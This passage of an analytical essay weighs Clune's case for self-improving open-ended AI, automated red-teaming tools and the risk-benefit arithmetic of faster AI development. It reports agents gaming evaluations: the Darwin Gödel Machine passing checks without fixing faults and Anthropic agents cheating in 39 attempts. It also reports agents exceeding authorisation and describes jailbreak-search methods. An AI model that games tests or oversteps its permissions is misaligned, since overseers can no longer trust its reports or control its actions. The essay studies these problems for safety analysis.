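The objection weakens some of his claims more than others. Researchers could compare runs with and without predators and learn that predators make intelligence more likely, even if they understood none of the resulting minds. They would have to study how those minds work to learn why predators help.

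Even very small evolved programs can be hard to analyze. Lenski and colleagues replaced each instruction in their successful programs with a blank, one at a time, to see which ones were needed for EQU, a function that compares two strings. One program seemed to need only 17, fewer than the 19 in the shortest program the researchers could write. A closer look showed that it contained backups that took over when a single instruction was missing, so the test had undercounted the instructions involved. If this can happen in such a small program, similar tests on a general AI could easily mislead people.

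Clune proposes comparing many different minds, which might help researchers recognize which parts every intelligence needs and which are accidents of one mind's history. Comparison has worked well for biologists and would probably help here too, but researchers would have to understand each mind well enough to know which parts correspond.

### Alien minds and cultures

Nobody has yet evolved anything that could be called a culture in Clune's sense, so there is very little evidence about how varied such cultures would be. The 23 populations that evolved EQU provide a small hint, because they reached the same ability by very different routes and with different machinery. The number of genetic changes before EQU first appeared ranged from 51 to 721, and the number of instructions it needed ranged from 17 to 43. Octopuses and crows suggest that animals also evolved intelligence by different routes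 and with different machinery.

The Avida results support Clune's expectation of variety in how minds work, but they don't show that those minds would have strange and valuable things to tell us. Every successful population in Avida evolved to perform the same operation because it earned the largest reward. Minds that evolved under similar pressures might likewise reach similar conclusions about mathematics and cooperation by different means, while very different pressures might produce minds so unlike ours that we could learn little from talking to them. The minds most worth talking to would presumably fall between these extremes, and nobody knows how common they would be.

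A culture also needs a population that communicates, disagrees and passes things on, probably over many generations. To study several cultures, researchers would have to create several societies and decide whether it would be ethical to switch one off, particularly if its members could suffer.

### How much of this needs general AI

Everything learned from the digital experiments so far came from systems that couldn't have harmed anyone. Lenski and colleagues ran Avida on a cluster of 64 ordinary processors, and Clune's networks took eight pixels as input. Many of the remaining questions can also be studied without general AI.

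| Question | What could help answer it | Does it need general AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Why do brains have modules and hierarchies? | Small evolved networks | No |
| Can a code and its interpreter arise together? | Simulations that start without either | No |
| Was the rise of oxygen a rare event? | Telescopes that examine the atmospheres of other planets | No |
| How often do simple nervous systems lead to flexible learning? | Larger simulations, and comparisons between animals | Probably not |
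| How often does general intelligence follow narrow intelligence? | Many runs of an AI-GA | Yes |
| What other minds and cultures are possible? | Several AI-GAs that succeed | Yes |

Mills and colleagues propose using telescopes to test whether evolution had hard steps. If there were none, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If oxygen were rare but simpler life common, photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen would look like a hard step.

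The questions that do need general AI are among the most interesting, and smaller experiments can't fully answer them. Knowing exactly how a crow's intelligence evolves, for example, wouldn't tell us how often intelligence like that leads to human-level intelligence. But answering these questions would also take the most repetition. A single successful AI-GA would show that one set of conditions can work, which we already know from Earth, and would add one more kind of mind. To learn how likely intelligence is, or how varied it can be, researchers would have to start the most dangerous process Clune describes many times, including in versions designed to produce minds as unlike ours as possible.

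A sensible programme would therefore begin with the safe questions and move gradually to riskier ones, perhaps pausing at something like the learning ability of an insect until people could control what came next. Choosing where to pause would be hard because, as Clune himself warns, ability could jump suddenly.

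## Whether open-ended methods make other AI systems safer

Clune's third reason for working on self-improving AI concerns tools that already exist, so people can check it now. He names three methods that he or others at Recursive helped develop, and says they can help developers find weaknesses in leading models and automatically patch them. The evidence that these methods find weaknesses is much stronger than the evidence that the patches last.

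### One model searching for another's faults

The methods share a basic design. One language model, the tester, writes a question or task for a second model, the target. A judge, often another language model, decides whether the target failed. If the result is new, or more serious than a similar earlier one, the program stores it in an archive. The program shows the tester part of the archive before its next attempt, so one failure can lead to a failure of a different kind. Developers can put filters around the target or retrain it on the failures.

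*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searches for prompts that make a model give unsafe replies. It keeps them in a grid of 100 cells, ten categories of harm by ten styles of prompt, and each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses no grid. A tester model proposes tasks on any subject, writes the code that scores them, and discards tasks too similar to earlier ones. It records both what the target model can do and what it can't. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) evolves attackers and defenders in a game where a language model has to keep a word secret.

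Variety matters because a search that rewarded only success would tend to find one weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Rainbow Teaming normally rejects a new prompt that is too similar to the one it came from. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed this filter, the share of stored prompts that worked rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became far more alike. A developer would probably learn less from the unfiltered prompts, even though more of them worked.

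### What the searches found

| Method | Target models | Result of the search | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B | Unsafe replies to about 92–98% of the stored prompts | Retraining of one Llama 2 model |
| Automated Capability Discovery | GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B | 1,330 to 2,873 new groups of tasks per run, some solved and some failed | None |
| Foundation Model Self-Play | GPT-4o mini | Ways past six of seven levels of defence | New filters and instructions around the model |

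Developers have since released several newer generations of models, so these success rates are weak evidence about current models. But they show that automated search could find many faults in models whose developers had already trained them to be safe.

Open-ended search seems to have contributed more here than in mathematics, where asking a model repeatedly often worked as well. Rainbow Teaming found more working prompts than a version that did not use its archive. In the secrecy game, a version without feedback on its earlier attackers' performance reliably got past only the two easiest levels. But a version that had this feedback and kept only its latest attacker instead of an archive also got past six levels, so feedback apparently mattered more than the archive in that game.

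Automated Capability Discovery covered the widest range of tasks, from arithmetic to interpreting legal texts, at about ten cents per task. It found that GPT-4o could solve a logic puzzle with 17 clues but could fail to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. A list of such failures is useful to a developer, though most of the ones Lu and colleagues describe are not dangerous. They recommend using the method to supplement existing safety tests.

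The automatic judges were fairly accurate. Human reviewers considered 92% of the tasks that GPT-4o had set for itself clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic judge about whether GPT-4o had solved them. But the judge was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, and it was least reliable on the hardest tasks, which is worrying if people want to use the method on systems that outperform them. Rainbow Teaming's judges could also overcount successes. In a cybersecurity test, the automatic evaluation counted every stored prompt as a success, while a human expert counted 80% to 94%, depending on the model.

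### Whether the repairs held

Only Rainbow Teaming's developers, Samvelyan and colleagues, retrained a model on the prompts they had found. They ran the search 15 times against the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which gave them 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse 1,200 of these and kept the other 300 for testing. The share of test prompts that worked fell from 92% before the retraining to 0.3%, or one prompt, afterwards.

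The model's other abilities declined only slightly. Its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 22.4% to 21.9%, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 41.2% to 40.5%. The model also resisted prompts from a different automated method, whose success rate fell from 14% to zero, so it had learned more than how to recognize Rainbow Teaming's style.

But the 300 test prompts came from the same search, which had targeted the model before its retraining. A real adversary would look for whatever weaknesses remained. Samvelyan and colleagues did this by running the whole search again on the retrained model, and the success rate rose to 39%. That is less than half of the original 92%, but more than a hundred times the 0.3% a developer would have seen from the first test alone.

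They expect further rounds of searching and retraining to help more. If every round cut the success rate by the same proportion as the first, five rounds would bring it down to about 1%. They didn't test this. Later weaknesses might be harder to remove, or the model might start refusing harmless requests.

Dharna and colleagues repaired the defences in their game without changing the model. They chose 18 attackers that had together beaten the first six levels, then asked the program to write new defences against them that still answered harmless questions properly. Within ten rounds, none of the 18 succeeded. Dharna and colleagues suggest that automated self-play would probably fix weaknesses as soon as it found them.

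That is too optimistic, because stopping the 18 known attackers doesn't show that the new defences would stop an attacker the search hadn't yet produced. Open-ended search also wasn't needed for the repair. The version without feedback fixed the same weaknesses, so the language model could apparently write a good patch once somebody showed it the problem.

### Similar gains from conventional research

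By August 2026, researchers at Anthropic had automated much more of the repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to work on, including deception, invented claims and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a way to retrain a small model, train it for about half an hour and receive the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their results, but they couldn't train on the benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

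For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also appeared for almost every failure in audits by Petri, a program designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. This is stronger evidence about unseen cases than Rainbow Teaming's 300 prompts, but much of the faulty behaviour remained. In two comparisons on agreeing with mistaken users, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

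The agents also outperformed people, though the comparison favored the agents. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours on an idea for reducing one of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

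In an early experiment on a leading model, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised that version's score on the ten failures to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The score covers only those ten failures, so it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's safety training.

None of this required an AI-GA, and the agents' success depended little on how widely they explored. On the problem of agreeing with users, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. Chen and colleagues also ran a version that accepted only ideas a language model rated as novel. In the audits, this version did much better on one failure and worse on another.

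These results still offer some support for open-endedness researchers' ideas. The agents' shared record of earlier attempts worked somewhat like an archive, and removing it made the results worse, though only in a single run. Even if varying the ideas didn't help, varying the tests mattered, because training against one benchmark didn't produce improvements that generalized. The agents were also AI systems improving other AI systems, which supports Clune's broader claim that automated AI research can help make AI safer.

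The two approaches could be useful together. Anthropic's agents need a benchmark to work against, but Chen and colleagues say some failures have none because they are new or were too minor in weaker models. A search like Automated Capability Discovery might find such failures early enough for people to build benchmarks for them. This is a good reason to keep funding open-ended testing, even though conventional methods have become very good at repairing known faults.

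### Passing the test without fixing the fault

All these methods depend on the test measuring what people care about. Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that rewrites its own code, to reduce a fault, and it sometimes satisfied the check without removing the fault. They conclude that a measure stops being reliable once a system optimizes for it.

Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's agents also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. None of the reported methods came from those 39. Most of the cheating was resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. The researchers warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could manipulate the evaluation itself.

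Honest agents could still mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research may contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, especially on tasks where people can't easily judge the work. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. Rainbow Teaming's retrained model is a small example of how this could happen, because someone who saw only the 0.3% would have considered the problem solved.

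### Whether the gains offset the added risk

Finding faults in current models is a by-product of open-endedness research. The three methods Clune names use ordinary language models as testers, and a company could develop all of them without starting a self-improvement loop. Their success therefore supports funding more testing, but doesn't by itself support building what Recursive wants to build.

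Safety tools produced by work on self-improving AI would offset its danger only if they removed more risk than the work adds, counting only tools that wouldn't otherwise exist. Suppose the work adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its safety tools remove 1.5 points. If conventional laboratories would have produced tools that removed 1.2 of those points anyway, the work has removed only 0.3 points, so it has raised the chance of a catastrophe by 0.7 points overall.

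The papers on these methods report the share of prompts that worked, the number of tasks found, wins in a game or scores on benchmarks. None of them estimates how much the methods raise or lower the chance of a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues believe the benefits of their research outweigh its risks, but they don't estimate either. They are confident that their own experiments were safe but acknowledge that larger versions might not be.

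The faults these tools find are also mostly different from the dangers that Clune considered specific to AI-GAs in 2019. Preventing chatbots from giving harmful replies that could help criminals is worthwhile, but Clune was most worried about a sudden jump in ability that nobody noticed, and a search for harmful replies wouldn't reveal one. Automated Capability Discovery is more relevant because it looks for unexpected abilities. A laboratory that ran it after every round of self-improvement might catch a jump early, provided the new system showed its full ability on the tests.

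Some of the tools could also add to the risk. Dharna and colleagues point out that attackers could use such a search to find weaknesses and keep them secret. Lu and colleagues suggest that models could learn from the tasks their program invents, which might help them improve themselves. The same archive of tasks could therefore make AI more capable as well as safer, and any estimate of the offset would have to include both effects.

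### Tools that grow with the systems they test

Advocates reply that safety tools will have to improve along with the systems they test. Any fixed set of tests eventually becomes too easy. Clune promises that he and his colleagues will keep developing these tools as AI becomes more powerful, and Lu and colleagues expect better models to be better testers. In their experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than twice as many new groups of tasks for GPT-4o as GPT-4o did when testing itself.

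The advocates are right that the tools must keep improving, but a tester doesn't have to improve itself. Developers can replace the model inside it with a newer one, as they already do. The tester may not even need to be stronger than the model it tests. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general capability index, and the unfinished Opus 4.8 it helped retrain scored 158. That gap is far too small to show whether people could use a much weaker system to test a superintelligence.

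Faster self-improvement could also make it harder for the testers to keep up. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get, while some dangerous failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. A laboratory that speeds up both kinds of research might therefore leave safety further behind capability.

The reply is more persuasive if Clune is right that somebody will build self-improving AI whatever Recursive does. The world would then badly need good testers, and a careful laboratory with its own self-improving system could practise testing on it before less careful laboratories caught up. But that is a reason to have the testers working before the system becomes dangerous. Clune says Recursive will scale up its safety efforts "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful, which leaves a company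 that is racing to build the system to decide when more safety work is needed.

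## How much risk the promised benefits could justify

Reaching advanced AI sooner would save people who would otherwise die waiting for its cures, but a more dangerous route to it could kill everyone. Neither Clune nor Recursive has published a calculation that weighs the lives saved against that risk. The calculation is simple, and even with invented numbers it shows which assumptions matter most.

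### Five years of cures against a catastrophe

Suppose the open-ended route would bring advanced AI $T$ years sooner than the next-best route. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the open-ended route ends in a catastrophe that kills everyone, and $p_0$ the chance that the other route does. Let $b$ be the good that advanced AI does in a year, and let $L$ be the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, including the future benefits of AI.

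If the open-ended route goes well, humanity gets $T$ extra years of benefits and keeps $L$, so the route's expected value is $(1-p_1)(bT+L)$. The other route has no head start and is worth $(1-p_0)L$. The open-ended route is better when

$$(1-p_1)\,b\,T > (p_1-p_0)\,L.$$

In words, the value of the head start times the chance of surviving to enjoy it must exceed the value of everything humanity could lose times the added chance of losing it. The break-even risk is the value of $p_1-p_0$ at which the two sides are equal. Most of the promised benefits belong in $L$, because either route would bring them unless something went wrong. The better the future an advocate describes, the larger $L$ therefore becomes.

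The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year. If we round this to 60 million and assume that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths and arrive five years sooner by the open-ended route, the head start would save 150 million people. Dividing that by a world population of about 8.2 billion gives a break-even risk of about 1.8%.

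Counting lives treats the deaths of a 90-year-old and a child as equal losses. Many of the people AI would save are old, and might gain 15 years each. A catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person now alive, by Bostrom's estimate of remaining life expectancy. On these figures, the head start would save 2.25 billion years of life and a catastrophe would take 328 billion, so the break-even risk falls to about 0.7%.

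Counting future generations further lowers the risk that the benefits could justify, while expecting AI to greatly extend lives raises it. The table shows both cases, with $p_0$ set to zero. The calculations assume 100 billion future people who would each live 73 years, and use Bostrom's figure of another 1,400 years for extended lives.

| What one counts | Gain from five years' head start | Loss in a catastrophe | Break-even risk |
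|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people alive today | 150 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 1.8% |
| Their years of life | 2.25 billion years | 328 billion years | 0.7% |
| Years of life, including future generations | 2.25 billion years | 7.6 trillion years | 0.03% |
| Extended lives, if AI prevents half of deaths | 210 billion years | 11.5 trillion years | 1.8% |
| Extended lives, if AI prevents nearly all deaths | 420 billion years | 11.5 trillion years | 3.5% |

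These are only illustrations, since nobody knows $T$ or $b$, and clinical trials would probably delay the cures after the AI arrived. Wealth, education and other benefits would raise the break-even risk. But even 1,400-year lives raise it only to 3.5%, because a catastrophe would take those long lives from everybody, while the head start secures them only for the people who would have died during the five years.

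The formula also ignores the fact that hurrying would bring any catastrophe five years earlier, along with the cures. Suppose both routes carry a 10% risk. With ordinary lifespans, the faster route gains about 2 billion years of life on average from its cures. But it also has a 10% chance of taking five more years from 8.2 billion people, an average loss of 4.1 billion years. Hurrying would therefore lose more years of life than it gained, even though it didn't make a catastrophe more likely. On these figures, the losses exceed the gains whenever the shared risk is above about 5%. With 1,400-year lives the effect is negligible, so someone who thinks AI is dangerous by any route has to assume very long lives, or some other enormous benefit, to justify hurrying.

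### What economic growth could justify

Some published models imply that far more risk than this is acceptable. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much danger of extinction faster economic growth could justify. He supposes that AI would raise annual consumption growth from 2% to 10%, and that each year of running it would carry a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figures.

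His rule is to keep running the AI as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their annual consumption. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more. Under his rule, at a 1% risk, they should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

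How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called $\gamma$. At $\gamma=1$, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At $\gamma=2$, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, they should never start, at either value of $\gamma$.

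In a second model, society takes the whole risk when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk that Jones finds acceptable. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

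Jones considers values of $\gamma$ above 1 more plausible, because at 1 or below people would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for unlimited wealth. Above 1, even unlimited wealth justifies only a few percent risk of death, because it can make people only so much better off. Longer life justifies much more risk, so Clune was wise to base his 2026 case more on curing disease than on abundance.

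Jones finds that if AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk. But if AI also lengthens lives, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. In his simplest example, everyone's lifespan permanently doubles, and someone who values all years equally would accept a 50% chance of extinction in exchange.

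That result depends on the choice being between this AI and none at all. If a safer kind of AI could double lifespans ten years later, nearly all of those future generations would get their longer lives without the gamble. Jones acknowledges that waiting for the risk to fall may be better, but he doesn't model it. (Since writing the paper, he has taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, as Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* discloses.) Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and in August 2025 reported an error in the code. In the corrected version, pausing was best in some cases.

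### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom's 2026 paper contains the highest number in this debate. He compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and counts only the interests of people who are alive today. Without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which works out at roughly 1,400 years. Launching gives people more years on average if the chance $x$ of killing everyone satisfies

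$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would still be 33%.

Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like playing Russian roulette, since everyone alive today is going to die without it. This is a good reply to people who treat the present as safe. But the 1,400-year figure is speculative. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that neither his paper nor a later interview offers any clinical evidence for it.

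The 97% figure also can't be used to decide whether to take the open-ended route, because it assumes that the alternative is never having advanced AI, which hardly anyone proposes. With the same 1,400-year lives and a safer alternative five years away, the acceptable added risk was at most 3.5%. Similarly, a patient would accept a very dangerous operation if it were the only one available, but wouldn't accept much extra danger to have it a few days sooner.

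Bostrom knows this, and most of his paper is about how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at $p$ and safety research reduces it at a steady rate $r$. Let $m_0$ be people's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, and $m_1$ their chance afterwards. The best delay is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or no delay at all if this comes out negative. Put roughly, it is worth waiting another year if that year's safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula recommends waiting about eight months. If it starts at 50%, it recommends about nine years. Both very fast and very slow safety research favour an early launch, because the first soon finishes the job and the second makes waiting pointless.

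But the model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own daily figure. The actual death rate is lower, about 0.75%, because most deaths come in old age and most people alive today are not old. Using that rate in his formula raises the recommended delay in the first example from eight months to about 11 years. The right answer is probably somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is much longer than eight months.

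Bostrom tests several other assumptions. People who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with their lives, should usually wait longer. If life would be much better after superintelligence, that is a reason to launch sooner. A breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence would change the answer most. If it cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, he says, people would lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

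Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly, in many cases for months or a few years, before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the real system to study. This advice suits the open-ended route badly, because developers would have to know when they had built the dangerous system, and Clune's greatest fear in 2019 was that they wouldn't notice. Bostrom's model of safety testing is also discouraging, because its tests usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, and the break-even risks for a five-year head start are smaller than that difference.

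*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. Bostrom recalls showing in 2003 that if those people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. If civilization could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years, far longer than anyone proposes. He hasn't abandoned this view. When he introduced the paper in an online post, he said he had planned to analyse future people's interests too but left them for later work that "might never get done". In the discussion under the post, he apparently adds that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct. Anyone who cites the 97% as Bostrom's considered opinion about what humanity should do is therefore misreading him.

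### What an extra year or two would cost

Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay could cost many lives. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants the industry to slow down. He argues that spending "an extra year or two" on safety research before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that researchers can learn much more from today's models.

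The table applies the break-even formula to such a delay, again using 60 million deaths a year. The last two columns show how many percentage points the delay would have to cut from the chance of a catastrophe to be worthwhile for people alive today.

| Delay | Lives lost if AI would have prevented half of deaths | Reduction in risk needed | Reduction needed if AI would have prevented every death |
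|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 million | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 2 years | 60 million | 0.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 years | 300 million | 3.7 points | 7.3 points |

Sixty million deaths is comparable to the toll of the Second World War, and supporters of a slowdown should take it seriously. The figure is probably too high, since existing AI would keep helping to develop drugs during the delay and the cures would take years to arrive anyway. But a small reduction in risk would be enough to justify the delay.

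Whether safety research could achieve it depends mostly on how large the risk is. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If he is right, two years would be worthwhile even on the most generous view of AI's benefits if they removed a thirtieth of the danger. If the risk is only 1%, two years would have to remove nearly three-quarters of it in the less generous case, and in the more generous case they wouldn't be worthwhile even if they removed all of it. In 2026, as Amodei describes, agents at several AI companies exceeded what their developers had authorised them to do. This is a reason to put $p_1$ well above 1% for systems that act and improve themselves with little supervision, though it doesn't establish the exact figure.

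Amodei's critics say a delay of a year or two isn't enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He thinks learning to make superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, and that this probably requires an agreement with China. A ten-year delay could lead to the loss of 300 million lives. Accepting that loss would be appalling if the risk were 2%, but reasonable if the risk were 30% and the delay removed most of it.

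The steps under discussion would gain much less time. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has volunteered to try a 14-day wait. If it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, the group expects delays of about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for office work. Anthropic is also postponing one large training run by six weeks, which the group thinks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

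Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a badly managed delay could make things worse. For example, work could move to secret or military projects, hardware could keep improving during a pause so that progress afterwards was sudden, or a temporary ban could become permanent. These possibilities make the expected reduction in risk smaller, and for a clumsy national ban they might cancel it entirely. They matter much less when a leading company gives up a few months of its own lead, which Bostrom considers a relatively attractive kind of pause.

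### If somebody will build it anyway

Clune's belief that self-improving AI is inevitable weakens the promised benefits as a reason for his own work. If he is right, the cures will come whether or not Recursive exists, and his work can change only how soon the technology arrives and how safe it is. He therefore can't credit Recursive with all of the cures. By the same reasoning, he isn't responsible for all of the risk.

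If Recursive brought the cures forward by even one month, and AI could prevent half of all deaths, the company would save 2.5 million people. Few scientists have saved as many. But that is only 0.03% of the world's population, so if the company's work raised the chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.03 percentage points, it would do more harm than good.

Clune has a better reply, based on safety. He wants the best minds working on self-improving AI, especially people who care about the risks, because somebody less careful might otherwise build it first. Suppose Recursive has a 10% chance of building it first, and its system would be five percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe than the one a rival would otherwise have built. Recursive's existence would then lower the overall risk by half a percentage point. That would save 41 million lives on average, as many as would be saved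 by cures arriving 16 months earlier.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends his own company in a similar way. He argues that the risk depends on what developers do, so building AI isn't like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Anthropic tries to start what he calls a race to the top, in which good safety practices attract staff and customers and other companies copy them. He is right that $p_1$ isn't fixed, but the break-even risk still matters because developers need to know how low they have to bring $p_1$ before going ahead.

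But a new competitor also changes what the others do. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example, it induces other companies to race towards it too. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". In the example above, suppose that Recursive's presence made its rivals hurry. If that raised the risk by 0.6 points in the 90% of cases where one of them won, it would cancel the benefit of having a careful competitor.

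If the open-ended route is still the more dangerous one, as Clune judged in 2019, his company, Recursive, also has to be more careful than its rivals just to be as safe as they are. The argument from inevitability could justify joining the race with the safest method available, but it gives no reason to choose a riskier one.

Some people who want to go ahead don't think superintelligence is inevitable. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026), argues that recent progress depends on a huge flow of investment, and that a pause would probably scare investors away for so long that humanity might miss its best chance of ever building superintelligence. That would make Bostrom's comparison between launching and never launching more relevant, because the whole benefit would be at stake. But if a pause could stop the technology, nobody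 can excuse building it on the grounds that it was coming anyway, so advocates weaken the argument from inevitability when they strengthen the argument from enormous benefits, and vice versa.

For the next few years, politics gives some support to the claim that the technology is inevitable. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, while China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. But governments that refuse to stop a technology can still change how quickly it arrives, and the calculation is about a change of a year or two.

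### Consent and who gains

A heart patient can consent to risky surgery, but a company that launches a self-improving AI takes the risk for billions of people, most of whom have never heard of the company, without their consent.

People of different ages also have very different interests. Suppose an 85-year-old has a 10% chance of dying each year, and therefore a 41% chance of dying within five years. If superintelligence would let her live for centuries, she should want it five years sooner even if this raised the risk of catastrophe by as much as about 41 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old has only about a 0.35% chance of dying in those five years, so he should refuse any added risk above 0.35 percentage points. The 85-year-old can rationally accept more than a hundred times as much added risk, and we can't see this conflict in an average for the whole population.

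Poor people may also have more reason to accept the risk than rich people. Jones points out that extra consumption matters much more to someone who has very little. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should therefore move faster than one that weighs everyone equally. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, particularly by well-off people who find it easy to recommend waiting.

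But the argument works only if the worst-off get the benefits. Bostrom's paper leaves out most questions about who would benefit. Poor people who never received the new medicines would have faced the same risk as everyone else and gained nothing. A company that uses the poor as a reason to hurry ought to explain how it will get the medicines to them.

People don't always want what these models imply they should, either. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so he has more to gain from haste than a student does, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Older people also care about their grandchildren, though Bostrom points out that younger people care about their parents too.

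The people who decide whether to deploy AGI aren't typical of those who bear the risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A founder who also expects wealth and fame has further reasons to go ahead. Binder concludes that better safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because they could persuade someone to launch who would otherwise have waited.

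Nobody could get the consent of 8.2 billion people, and requiring it would let a single person keep cures from everyone else. Waiting also harms people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who will die before the cures arrive. Since either choice affects people who haven't consented to it, the decision should belong to institutions that answer to the public. Amodei says society must have a say and that a slower pace would give it time to deliberate. Lifland expects governments to make serious mistakes in judging which systems are too dangerous, but would still rather let them block a system than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

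To use that power well, voters would need to know what risk the developers think they are taking and how much sooner they expect to deliver the cures. Children and people not yet born would have no vote, although they have the most years to lose.
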